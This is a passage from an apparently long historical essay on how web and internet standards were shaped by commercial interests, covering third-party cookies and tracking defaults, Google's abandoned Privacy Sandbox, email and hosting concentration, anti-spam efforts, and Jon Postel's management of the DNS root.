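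Kristol replied that the default threatened one business model, not advertising itself. A network could still choose and deliver a banner without knowing which other sites the reader had visited. The networks also said that their profiles were anonymous and that they had no plans to attach names. That assurance became much less credible in January 2000, when the public learned that DoubleClick, which was merging with the marketing database company Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 users without their knowledge and intended to sell them.

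The networks also complained that nobody had told them about the standard. The mailing lists were open to anyone, but the networks didn't know the IETF was doing work that affected them. Kristol partly conceded the point: "Perhaps we were remiss not to inform them." He added that his group had been largely unaware of the networks too. DoubleClick was incorporated in January 1996 and first came up in the group's discussions that June.

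The complaint exposes a weakness in the IETF's version of openness, which works best for people who already know a discussion is taking place. But the complaint doesn't explain the outcome. The networks argued their case at length after February 1997, but the working group kept its default, and the networks got what they wanted from the browser makers instead.

### Would a faster standard have worked?

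Kristol thought timing mattered a great deal. The text of RFC 2109 was essentially complete in July 1996, seven months after the subgroup began, and was published seven months later. During those fourteen months, Internet Explorer became a serious competitor to Navigator, which had been the only important browser. Online shops invested in software that used Netscape's cookies, and advertising networks became common. The engineers had hardly any opponents when they started, but by the end an industry regarded their text as an attack.

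Publication in July 1996 would probably have helped with the technical problems, since fewer sites and browsers would have needed to change, but it is much less likely to have changed the default. Navigator had supported cookies since September 1994, more than a year before the subgroup existed, and the IETF can't compel anyone to implement a standard. Netscape also already knew about the proposal, since one of its engineers helped write the document.

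Kristol also offered a financial explanation, which fits the evidence better. Netscape and Microsoft were giving browsers away to gain market share while selling server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted advertising, which was easiest to target with third-party cookies. Netscape and Microsoft had little reason to offend paying customers on behalf of people who got the browser free.

Finishing the RFC sooner might still have made a difference if one of the browser makers had turned tracking off by default before its customers cared about the setting. Turning tracking on later would have been a visible decision that someone had to defend, whereas leaving it on needed no announcement. But a browser maker would have had to be willing to act in 1996, and a finished RFC could not make one willing.

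### Surveillance as a business model

*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, is the best-known account of the business that grew from such tracking. Zuboff traces that business to Google in the early 2000s. Google had used search records to improve its search engine, but under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, it began using them to predict which advertisements a person would click. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data that a company collects beyond what its service needs. Companies use this data to make predictions, which they sell to business customers. She argues that competition pushes companies from watching people towards steering them, because the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to influence it.

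In a 2019 review, the critic Evgeny Morozov objected that Zuboff presents ordinary profit-seeking as a new economic system and is too gentle with the older kind of capitalism. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that she too readily believes what advertising companies tell clients about their power to persuade. He considers monopoly the greater danger.

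The history of cookies supports Zuboff's claim that companies chose this model and that the technology did not make it inevitable. Engineers had specified a web with third-party tracking off by default, and it would have worked. The history fits less well with her emphasis on Google, because DoubleClick and its competitors were already building their business on user profiles by 1997, and Google did not buy DoubleClick until 2008.

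Doctorow's doubts about persuasion are harder to settle. Mayer and Narayanan write in *Deconstructing Google's excuses on tracking protection* that there is little trustworthy evidence on how much more valuable tracking-based advertising is than other kinds. The businesses that pay for it may therefore be overestimating its value, but their willingness to pay was enough to influence browser makers.

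### Labels and requests

The next attempts kept the default and tried to inform users or let them object. In May 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, started the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A site would describe its privacy policy by answering a fixed set of multiple-choice questions in a machine-readable form, and the browser would compare the answers with the user's preferences. Shah and Kesan report that Microsoft planned for Internet Explorer 6 to accept third-party cookies from advertising networks only if the networks supplied such a policy.

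Internet Explorer could read a site's P3P privacy policy but could not check whether it was true, and it did not reliably check that there was a policy at all. Google later filled the policy field with a sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer still accepted Google's cookies. Most other browsers never used P3P to control cookies.

Do Not Track, which browsers began offering in 2011, added one line to each web request asking the site not to track the user. Like robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, it depended on the recipient's cooperation. A W3C group spent years trying to agree on what counted as tracking and how sites should respond to the signal.

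Cooperation on Do Not Track broke down over whether browsers should send the signal by default. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it unless the user turned it off. Advertising trade groups responded that their members did not have to honour it, because a signal sent automatically did not express the user's choice. They had not applied that reasoning to third-party cookies, which most people accepted only because their browsers did so automatically. The W3C closed the Do Not Track working group in 2019 without completing a standard.

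The Web Almanac's *Privacy* chapter for 2025, part of an annual survey of millions of web pages, finds that about 43% of the 10,000 most popular sites have code to detect Do Not Track, but that most advertisers ignore it. Users can turn on its successor, Global Privacy Control, to ask sites not to sell or share their data, and California law requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid objection. Firefox and the privacy-focused browser Brave support it. California will also require browsers to offer the setting by 2027, and the Web Almanac expected Chrome to add it in 2026. A browser can't force a site to obey either signal, but ignoring Global Privacy Control carries a legal risk.

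### Browsers that changed the default

From its release in 2003, Apple's Safari came close to following the rule in RFC 2109 by refusing most cookies from sites the user had not visited. The block had gaps, and in 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled Safari users while bypassing their settings. Apple introduced a stronger system, Intelligent Tracking Prevention, in 2017, and by 2020 Safari was blocking all third-party cookies by default. Poulton's *Paid Media Updates* begins its account of Google's own plans for cookies in 2017.

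Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, took longer. In 2013 it planned a default like Safari's but held it back after the advertising industry objected. It then supported the Cookie Clearinghouse, a Stanford project to compile lists of third-party cookies that browsers should accept or block. List Apart's *The Hands in the Cookie Jar* reported at the time that no browser maker, including Mozilla, had committed to using the lists in a public release. Firefox began blocking cookies from known tracking companies for all users in 2019. Ctrl.blog's *My thoughts on Firefox blocking tracking/ad cookies by default* explains that a listed company can't easily escape by moving to a new domain, because the owners of thousands of other sites would have to update its code on their pages.

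These changes suggest that 1996 was not the only chance. Apple and Mozilla changed the default when the advertising industry was far larger than when RFC 2109 appeared. Apple made most of its money from devices, and Mozilla from agreements with search engines. Neither depended on selling tracking to advertisers, as Kristol's explanation about paying customers would predict.

### Google's abandoned phase-out

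Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns most of its revenue from advertising. In August 2019 it announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let the browser handle some of the targeting and measurement of advertisements, so that companies wouldn't need to track individuals. One tool, Topics, had the browser infer a few general interests from a user's browsing history and pass them to advertisers.

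Google at first argued that simply blocking cookies would push companies towards less visible methods such as fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its combination of fonts, settings and hardware. The engineer Benjamin Franz had given the IETF a similar warning in 1996. Mayer and Narayanan called Google's argument "disingenuous" and an excuse for Chrome being far behind Safari and Firefox on privacy. In January 2020 Google promised to end third-party cookies "within two years", but it repeatedly postponed the deadline, as TechRadar's *The goodbye that never was* describes.

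The plan worried competition regulators because Google also competed with the companies that relied on those cookies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in 2021. According to its final decision (CMA, 2025), it was originally concerned that Google might stop its rivals from tracking users while continuing to track them itself, favour its own advertising services by moving key functions into Chrome, and deny users a real choice about their data. In February 2022 Google made binding commitments to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, and not discriminate against competitors.

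Google retreated in stages. *Google ends third party cookie phaseout plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the company was ready to begin the full phase-out in January 2024 when the CMA ordered a pause. In July 2024 Google said it would keep the cookies and ask every Chrome user to choose whether to allow them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025), the Google vice-president in charge, cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers, along with changes in technology and regulation. On 17 October 2025 Google retired most of the Sandbox tools, including Topics. Chavez (2025) gave low adoption as one reason in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*.

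The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day. All fifteen respondents to its consultation had opposed this, several because they feared Google would revive the plan once nobody was supervising it. The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on Google removing third-party cookies, which was no longer going to happen, and that it could open a new case if Google changed course.

The CMA made removing the cookies slower and riskier for Google, though it did not order Google to keep them, and it would not let Google shut competitors out in the name of privacy. Google's replacement was also weak. From the test results, the CMA concluded that publishers using the Sandbox tools would earn materially less than they did with third-party cookies. But the tests took place while the cookies were still available, so they can't show what advertisers would have paid if nobody had them.

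Reactions depended on which kind of control people cared about. James Rosewell of Movement for an Open Web, the group whose complaint had prompted the case, called the result "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. Olejnik, who had served on the W3C's architecture group when the project began, found the reversal "deeply troubling" for privacy in *Google won’t kill third-party cookies after all*. AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reported that the UK's privacy regulator had also been unhappy with Google's change of plan in 2024. Keeping the cookies preserved access for Google's competitors, but it also let them and Google keep tracking users who did not want to be tracked.

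### Where the default stands

Chrome still blocks third-party cookies by default only in Incognito, its private browsing mode. To block them in ordinary browsing, users must change a setting, as InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026) explained to Ukrainian readers in October. Other protections have weakened. *Google Chrome's next update will mark the end of popular ad blockers* (Schoon, 2026) reported in June that Google was closing the last loophole that let Chrome users run older ad-blocking extensions.

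The Web Almanac found at least one third-party tracker on 75% of web pages in 2025. Google was present on 61% of pages and Facebook on at least 22%. The Web Almanac's *Cookies* (2025) chapter found that third parties set 60% of cookies on the million most popular sites and 78% on the top thousand. Half of all cookies had a lifetime of about a year or more.

Some third-party cookies have other uses, such as detecting automated traffic, so the number of third-party cookies isn't a direct measure of tracking. That number also excludes tracking that uses a site's own cookies. Google Analytics, which measures visits for site owners, sets this kind of cookie on more than 60% of the million sites, and a browser that blocks only third-party cookies will accept it.

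## How open protocols came to be dominated by a few companies

Google and Facebook built their tracking networks on a web whose standards anyone could still read and implement. Email, web hosting and the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, also still use open protocols, but a few companies run a large share of these services.

Mark Nottingham, a former member of the Internet Architecture Board, tried to work out what standards could do about this in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, December 2023). He calls an internet function centralised when one organisation or a handful has exclusive power to watch how people use it, take it over, control it or charge others for it. The function may be a protocol such as IP or something built on top, such as social networking. A company with that power can shape what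 people do with the function or refuse to let them do it.

Nottingham distinguishes this from technical centralisation, in which a function depends on a single machine or link, and from political centralisation, in which one country controls the supply of a function to the whole internet. Engineers can fix technical centralisation by spreading the work over several machines, but a company that does this can still be the only one that decides who may use the service. Some central control is unavoidable. The DNS, for example, needs a single agreed root so that a name leads to the same place for everybody.

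### Why users stay with the larger service

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Suppose Ana has 100 friends, of whom 80 use a messaging service called Big and 20 use one called Small, and neither service delivers messages to the other. Each friend she can reach is worth one point to her, and Small's better design is worth another 30. She gets 80 points from Big and 50 from Small, so she stays with Big even though she thinks it is the worse product. She would do better on Small only if more than 35 of her friends used it, but each of them is waiting for the others to switch. If everyone switched at once, Ana would get 130 points.

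Now suppose the two services have to deliver each other's messages. Ana can reach all 100 friends from either, so Big is worth 100 points and Small 130. She switches without waiting for anyone else to. Installing both apps would also help her, but she would have to keep track of who uses which.

Interoperability doesn't remove economies of scale, the savings from spreading fixed costs over more users. If a good spam filter costs $10 million a year to develop, plus $1 a year per mailbox, a provider with 100 million mailboxes spends $1.10 a year on each, while one with 100,000 spends $101.

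In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, Nottingham (2023) recalls that he began the work with optimism but soon lost it. Adopting a standard is voluntary, and a company with most of the users has little reason to connect to its rivals. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets people on different servers message each other, much as email does, but many of the largest XMPP operators never allowed this. Google's chat service exchanged messages with outside XMPP servers from 2006, but its 2013 replacement did not.

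Standards bodies have no control over other causes. Engineers at the IETF can't change economies of scale, and they rarely have the information to judge whether a concentrated market is harmful. Refusing to standardise a protocol because companies might centralise it would achieve little, since IP, TCP and HTTP all carry centralised services. Decentralising one part of a system also tends to move control to another part. For example, a blockchain spreads record-keeping over many computers, but a handful of people may still control its code. Nottingham thinks standards bodies should focus on making it easy to switch providers, limiting what intermediaries can see, and having specifications ready when a law requires interoperability.

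### How spam made mail servers hard to run

Email has been interoperable from the start, so by Ana's arithmetic no provider should gain much from size. A domain's owner can run a mail server or name another company's server in a DNS entry called an MX record, and can later switch servers without changing anyone's address. SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, dates from 1982 and originally had no authentication. According to APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023), anyone could relay messages through anyone else's server.

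The engineers knew about unwanted messages before that. Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, pointed out that a computer on ARPANET could not refuse messages from a particular source and had to read everything that arrived. Postel, one of the internet's chief designers, suggested filtering inside the network by having its switching computers discard such messages on request.

For some years social pressure was enough to deter unsolicited advertising. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation, had an invitation to product presentations sent to ARPANET users on the US west coast. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* includes a message from the military agency that ran the network, which called the mailing "a flagrant violation" of the rule limiting the network to official business. Elizabeth Feinler, who kept the network's directory, added that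 advertising gave companies with access an unfair advantage over those without. She urged users to deal with the matter themselves or be "saddled with controls that will be a nuisance". Templeton thinks the reaction probably kept the problem from recurring for many years. It helped that the agency could identify the offender and telephone his boss.

In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with a US green card lottery on more than 5,500 boards of Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. Thuerk had thought his message was relevant news for its readers, but Canter and Siegel published a book arguing that the network's customs had no legal force and that entrepreneurs could ignore them. This was the more damaging kind of dispute on Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account of norms, because it was about whether the norm bound anybody.

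Administrators responded by organising a boycott. A volunteer group called MAPS published a list of the addresses of servers that sent or relayed spam, and any mail server could automatically check the list and refuse connections from them. The Debian project, which develops a free operating system, joined in February 1998, and its *MAPS* (1998) describes a network of administrators who voluntarily agreed to refuse such mail. That June, MAPS listed Microsoft's MSN service, which cut it off from servers that used the list. Vixie's *RBL Update* (1998) reports that Microsoft first moved its mail relays to new addresses, then called after three and a half days to say "ok, we give up" and promised to stop relaying mail for strangers.

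This was the engineers' self-government at its most effective, but like a private police force, it could punish the innocent and favor the powerful. Graham (2005), in *The Destiny of Blacklists*, complains that MAPS knowingly listed innocent servers to put pressure on the companies that owned them. According to 1999 class notes from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a rival list blocked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but removed it fairly quickly because of its standing, which the notes call "Justice for the Mighty". In August 2000 the market research firm Harris Interactive sued over its own listing, as Internet News' *Anti-Spam Organization Vows to Fight Lawsuit* (2000) reported. It wanted to stop companies from using the MAPS list, including Microsoft, which had been the target two years earlier.

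Engineers also added the authentication that SMTP lacked. SPF lets a domain list in the DNS the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a signature to each message, and DMARC tells receivers what to do when the checks fail. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) counts nearly 500 RFCs related to email and its security, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. Anyone may read and implement them, so the norm of openness survives in form, but even reading them is a burden for one person running one server.

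Passing these checks shows who sent a message but not whether anyone wants it, so receivers also rely on reputation, the record of what a sending address has done before. A small server sends too little mail to build much of a record, and its address may be in a block that a spammer also uses. If a large provider rejects a small server's mail by mistake, few of the provider's customers notice, whereas a small server that rejected mail from Gmail would quickly hear from its users.

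In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Fenollosa (2022) describes giving up his own mail server. He had sent no spam from his address in ten years, had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and had filled in the large providers' forms. They still rejected or silently deleted his mail, so he moved to one of them. He accuses the providers of doing this deliberately to stifle competition, though he partly withdraws the charge in a footnote. This is one man's experience, and low-effort filtering would explain it as well as malice does. He wanted providers to use temporary bans that grew longer with each offence, notify blocked senders, and give them some way to appeal. In 1998, a small operator could at least join a boycott that got Microsoft to respond.

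### The CAN-SPAM Act

By 2003, 36 US states had their own laws on spam. Twenty-two required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, 26 let recipients sue, and California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed beforehand. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act almost unanimously. It prohibited deceptive subject lines and some methods of harvesting addresses. Advertisers could send a first message without consent, but had to include a postal address and a way to opt out. The Act overrode state laws on commercial email, except those on deception, and gave recipients no right to sue. Enforcement fell to internet providers and the Federal Trade Commission, which got no extra money to do it. MX Logic, a technology company, found in 2004 that 97% of spam broke the new law.

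Coyne (2026) argues in *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* that this weakness owed much to the idea that governments could not or should not govern the internet. In 1998, President Clinton said that users, not governments, should supervise it. The Direct Marketing Association warned that heavy regulation could "strangle electronic commerce at birth". Advertisers said that state laws could not work on a medium without borders, and Congress accepted this argument and ended the states' experiments. When the federal law failed, people concluded that spam was unavoidable. Coyne sees the same argument about a "patchwork" of laws in current efforts to override state regulation of AI.

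Her best evidence that Congress had a choice is that it banned unsolicited fax advertisements in 1991, because they shifted costs onto the recipient, and the courts upheld the ban. Finn Brunton, a historian of spam, supports her in *Alternative Visions of the Internet* (2026). He finds that the early arguments about spam shared the premise, now rare, that it was up to users to decide what the network was for.

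An essay at Cato Unbound, a libertarian forum, draws the opposite lesson from the same law, arguing that legislators should not be trusted with the internet at all because CAN-SPAM "legalized bulk junk e-mail". The fax comparison also has limits, since someone who sends a fax pays for a call from a telephone line, while a spammer can send millions of messages at almost no cost from hijacked computers abroad. The European Union has required prior consent for most marketing email since 2003, but Europeans still need spam filters. A strict American law would probably have restrained respectable companies much more than criminals.

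Coyne concedes that no law would have ended spam, which she puts at about 160 billion messages a day, nearly half of all email. She argues more persuasively that because the law helped so little, filtering became the main defence, and the companies with the most mailboxes decided how it worked.

### How concentrated the services are

A domain's MX record publicly lists the servers that receive its mail, so researchers can count how many domains use each provider. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, does this daily for a list of the million most popular domains, about 659,000 of which accept mail. The share of mail-accepting domains that ran their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on 18 July 2026. On that date, Google received mail for 21.8%, Microsoft for 16.8%, and the next largest named provider for 1.9%. Berezin, who works for an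 email marketing firm, notes that the figures from before 2022 come from a somewhat different list, and that some outside security services look like a customer's own server.

Estimates of how concentrated email hosting is depend on which domains are sampled. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) covered 30 million domains in May, not just popular ones, and found that only 21.6% used Google or Microsoft. Many of the domains belong to small businesses whose email came bundled with their web hosting. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) examined five European national domains and found that the five largest mail hosts served 70% of domains under Estonia's, 66% under France's and 29% under Slovakia's. The leading host was a local company in all five, though Microsoft's share was growing.

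All three count domains, so gmail.com counts once no matter how many people use it. *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, instead examines messages, using the delivery records of 2.4 billion emails that reached customers of the Chinese provider Coremail between May and November 2024. Each server that handles an email adds a line to the header. For 105 million legitimate messages, these lines were complete and showed at least one server between the sender's computer and the last outgoing server. Microsoft's servers were on about 70% of those paths.

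Li and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A market split equally among four companies would score 25%, and any market above that counts as highly concentrated. The market for intermediate servers scored 40%. The messages were sent to customers of a Chinese provider, who don't receive a typical sample of the world's mail, but two-thirds of the messages came from outside China.

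Large receivers also set rules for everyone else. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy, and Berezin's data show a jump in adoption. But any policy met the requirement, even one that requested no action against suspect mail. Of the 458,467 domains with a policy in July 2026, only 46.9% had one that called for quarantining or rejecting such mail.

Hosting and content delivery, which means keeping copies of websites close to their visitors, are at least as concentrated. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) traced the network addresses of the million most popular sites to their owners. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' sites and shields them from attack, had 40.0% of the addresses the study could match. Amazon had 16.9%, and the top five companies together had 63.5%. A site with several addresses was counted once for each, which raises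 the shares of companies that spread a site's traffic across several addresses.

Seijsener summarises two earlier studies of the DNS. In one, the five largest providers answered queries for more than 20% of domains, and the hundred largest for more than 80%. In the other, five cloud companies sent over 30% of the queries that reached the Dutch and New Zealand registries. Researchers have begun to measure centralisation among the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, as in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026).

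### Outages, and the case for large providers

*The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) cites four large failures from 2025. In June, part of Cloudflare stopped working because one of its storage services depended on another company's cloud, which had failed. On 20 October, two automated processes at Amazon interfered with each other and deleted the DNS entry for a database service in Virginia, and applications around the world that relied on the service stopped working. Later that month, a faulty configuration change disabled Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery service. On 18 November, a file that Cloudflare distributes to all its machines grew too large for its software to read, and sites including X and ChatGPT were unreachable for hours.

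All of these companies had spare machines. Nottingham had written in RFC 9518 that large providers guard against any one component failing but generally run the same software everywhere, under one control system and one set of administrative habits. A fault in any of these can spread through the whole service at once. He also thought that customers could protect themselves by using two providers or switching quickly. The June failure shows that this is hard to do, because a customer may not know which other companies its provider depends on.

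The same sites would not necessarily have done better on their own. A small company's server also fails, and there may be nobody available to repair it. Nottingham gives large providers considerable credit. A content delivery network can serve a site for a fraction of what the owner would pay to do it alone, and specialists usually run a service more securely than amateurs. One company can also improve its product without waiting for hundreds of others to agree, which is why open systems often feel dated beside closed ones. Most Gmail users chose it over easily available alternatives, and they get its spam filter free because advertising covers the cost.

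The security argument is the least consistent of these. APNIC's article reports that 68% of large email providers did not validate DNSSEC, the signatures that prove a DNS answer is genuine, compared with 32% of smaller ones. Large providers prioritize delivery because their customers notice missing messages sooner than missing security checks. Some users also have more freedom to switch providers than others. A business with its own domain can leave Google and keep its addresses, but someone with a gmail.com address has to give it up.

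### The missing payment protocol

David Clark, who wrote the end-to-end paper with Saltzer and Reed, traces the dominance of a few companies to the internet's original design, which had no protocols for routing money. In 1995 an economist friend told him that the internet was about routing money and that he had "screwed up the money routing protocols". When Clark replied that he hadn't designed any, his friend said that was the point. Clark concludes, as Woods reported in July 2026, that companies like Facebook solved the problem for themselves and built hugely profitable businesses on the solution. He advises anyone who wants a decentralised system to settle how money will move first, "and the packets will come along".

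The web's designers reserved an HTTP response code, 402, for "Payment Required", but no standard ever defined how the payment should work. Publishers turned to advertising, which favored the companies with the largest audiences and the most data about them. In 2004 Bill Gates proposed a small postage charge for email, which ordinary users would hardly have noticed but spammers could not have afforded. According to Coyne, the proposal failed because people believed that the internet's democratic promise depended on free access.

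It is doubtful that an open payment protocol would have kept the internet decentralised. Payments carry a high risk of fraud, and Nottingham uses credit card processing as his example of a function that ends up with a few specialists. Control might have passed to the payment companies instead. Clark makes a stronger argument about which markets "tip" towards a single winner. He says people all have to be on Facebook to use it together, but one person can use Claude and another Gemini without either losing anything, so he doesn't expect one AI company to win everything.

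### Antitrust cases and interoperability duties

In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement, and later limited those deals to a year at a time. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026. In a separate case, a judge in Virginia ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology used to sell advertising space on websites. The government asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange.

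The FTC sued to make Meta, Facebook's parent company, sell Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 another judge in Washington ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta has a monopoly now, because TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users. He noted that people spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. The network effect that kept Ana with Big is weaker when most of what she watches comes from strangers. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

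The European Union has required interoperability directly. Under the Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, Meta must let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger on request, first for messages between two people and later for groups and calls. In March 2025, the European Commission told Apple in detail how to open iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones. Apple challenged the decision in court.

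In November 2025 Meta announced the first two connections to WhatsApp, with the little-known services BirdyChat and Haiket. WhatsApp users have to turn the feature on. Signal and Threema, two established rivals, had already said they would not connect, because they could not be sure WhatsApp would protect their users' data as they do. The Act places no similar duty on social networks, so a person who leaves Facebook still can't exchange posts with friends who stay.

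## How engineers' control of names and addresses became a dispute among states

Anyone can run a mail server, but the domain name system has a single root that everyone must share. Jon Postel managed it for years with little interference. His arrangement could not handle the fees and trademark disputes that came with commercial traffic, and in 1998 the US government handed the work to a new corporation, ICANN, but kept final authority. Other governments objected to that authority for the next eighteen years.

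### Why there is only one root

To find the address of www.example.org, a browser queries a resolver, a computer that the user's access provider usually runs. The resolver queries a root server to find the servers that keep the list for .org. It then queries one of those to find the server responsible for example.org, and queries that server for the address. Resolvers store answers for a while, so most lookups skip the root servers. The root servers all use copies of the same small file, which in 2000 listed about 250 top-level domains, such as .com and .fr, with the addresses of the servers responsible for each.

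Suppose two organisations published rival root files, and each gave .shop to a different company. Two people who clicked on the same link could then reach different sites. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains that a resolver cannot detect such a conflict and accepts the first answer it gets. The rivals could agree to divide the names, for instance by giving one of them every name with an odd number of letters. But both would have to follow that agreement, so they would be jointly managing a single root.

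A resolver needs the root servers' addresses before it can query them. Its software comes with a list, which many operators leave unchanged for years. They are free to choose another root, and several companies have offered one, but hardly any operators switch. The editor of the root file therefore depends on the consent of a great many operators, though most have never thought about whether to give it.

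The editor of the root file can create a top-level domain in minutes. Deleting a country's domain would gradually cut off the names under it, as resolvers' stored answers expired. A government that controlled the file could probably do this to an enemy only once, because root server operators abroad would then stop copying the file. Setting conditions for inclusion in the root is a more practical use of the power. A company that sells names under a domain has almost nothing to sell if the domain is missing from the root, so it will accept demanding conditions.

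### Postel's stewardship

The designers chose this hierarchy deliberately. Malcic recounts that Paul Mockapetris specified in 1983 that each name server would have authority over its whole domain until it delegated part of the domain. Every domain also needed a "responsible person", who in Postel's version had to be able to stop any computer in the domain that kept violating the protocols. Many of those given this job were vice-presidents and senior researchers who let their own passwords expire, and by the end of 1986 the designers had given most of the job to administrators.

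Postel ran the top of the hierarchy. In 1972, as a graduate student, he had proposed that "a czar (me?)" should hand out the numbers that standard protocols used. By the late 1980s his office at the University of Southern California was called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) and was also responsible for IP addresses and top-level domains. Defense Department grants paid for it. Postel personally picked the people who would run each country's domain. Under his 1994 rules, a domain went to the first applicant who had a decent connection, would act fairly and was acceptable to the domain's users. He avoided deciding what counted as a country by using a list from the International Organization for Standardization. If two people wanted the same name, the registration office would only give each the other's contact details.

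This was self-government without states in charge, but it was less open than the IETF's procedures. John Klensin, a fellow engineer, recalls in the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012) that Postel took advice privately and told people he had to make the final decision and take the blame if it went wrong. This arrangement worked while the people affected knew him and the names were worth little.

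### Registration fees and trademarks

In 1993 the National Science Foundation hired a company, Network Solutions, to register names under .com, .org and .net, and expected to pay it about $1 million a year. Registration was free to users. Postel told the Los Angeles Times (*Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*) that companies were soon registering 90% of the names, and that people asked why university research funds should pay for them. In September 1995 the foundation let Network Solutions charge $50 a year per name. The defence contractor SAIC had bought the company that year for $4.7 million and later sold it for billions, according to *Jon Postel's papers* (Gilmore, 2025).

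Network Solutions waited at least 30 days before sending a bill, so speculators could register thousands of names at no cost and offer them to the companies whose trademarks they matched. To protect itself from lawsuits, Network Solutions began freezing any name if someone else proved they owned an identical trademark. This policy favoured trademark owners, who generally had more money for lawyers, and departed sharply from Postel's rule that the registration office should stay out of such disputes.

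Postel wanted to end the monopoly by creating up to 150 new top-level domains in a year, but he couldn't get enough support. In September 1996 he started a wider discussion through the International Ad Hoc Committee. Nussbacher (1997), who served on the committee, says these organizations chose its members: the Internet Society, the Internet Architecture Board, IANA, the National Science Foundation, a trademark association and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

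The committee proposed seven new domains. Any number of competing companies, called registrars, could sell names in all seven and set their own prices (Satyendra, 1997). The registrars would form a Swiss non-profit, the Council of Registrars (CORE). A neutral contractor would keep the shared database so that two registrars couldn't sell the same name. Trademark disputes would go to mediation and arbitration with WIPO's help. The ITU later called the idea of sharing domains among competitors radical for its time.

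Nussbacher defended the process as fully public, with 8,000 emails in three months. The Domain Name Rights Coalition (1997), which represented small businesses and individuals, protested that "a few companies and organizations" had made everybody else second-class citizens of the internet. These descriptions could both be accurate, because anyone could send an email, as with the IETF's cookie standard, but that did not give small businesses a seat on the committee.

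Dave Crocker (1997) reported in *a view of Geneva meeting* that about 50 organisations came to Geneva intending to sign the plan, and that about 80 had signed by 1 May 1997. Larry Irving, the US assistant secretary of commerce, told Congress later that year that the plan had some 150 signatories. The Clinton administration nevertheless opposed it. The administration thought that the engineers had too little support from business and relied too much on intergovernmental bodies, including the UN agencies they had brought in to give the plan more authority.

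A lawsuit had meanwhile exposed how weak Postel's legal position was. In March 1997 a company called PGP Media demanded that Network Solutions add some 530 top-level domains to the root, then sued. Network Solutions asked IANA to confirm that it could change the root only on IANA's instructions. Faced with a possible antitrust suit, IANA denied having any authority over Network Solutions and said it could not create domains without a consensus of the internet community. Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation, which held the contract and ordered it in June to add nothing. The NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) records that on 1 July 1997 President Clinton directed the secretary of commerce to privatise the system.

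### The redirection of January 1998

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of other root servers and asked them to copy the root file from a machine at IANA instead of from Network Solutions. The Internet Hall of Fame says eight of the twelve servers switched, while Tech Monitor reported five at the time. Users noticed nothing, because the two files were identical. But if the arrangement had lasted, Postel could have added domains to those servers' copy without Network Solutions' cooperation.

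Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, was about to publish the government's own proposals. When he heard what had happened, he telephoned Postel and told him to reverse it. According to Gilmore, Magaziner threatened to end Postel's career on the internet. Magaziner later said he had mentioned criminal charges, though it is unclear which law would have applied. On 3 February Postel told the operators to switch back and announced that the "test" was complete.

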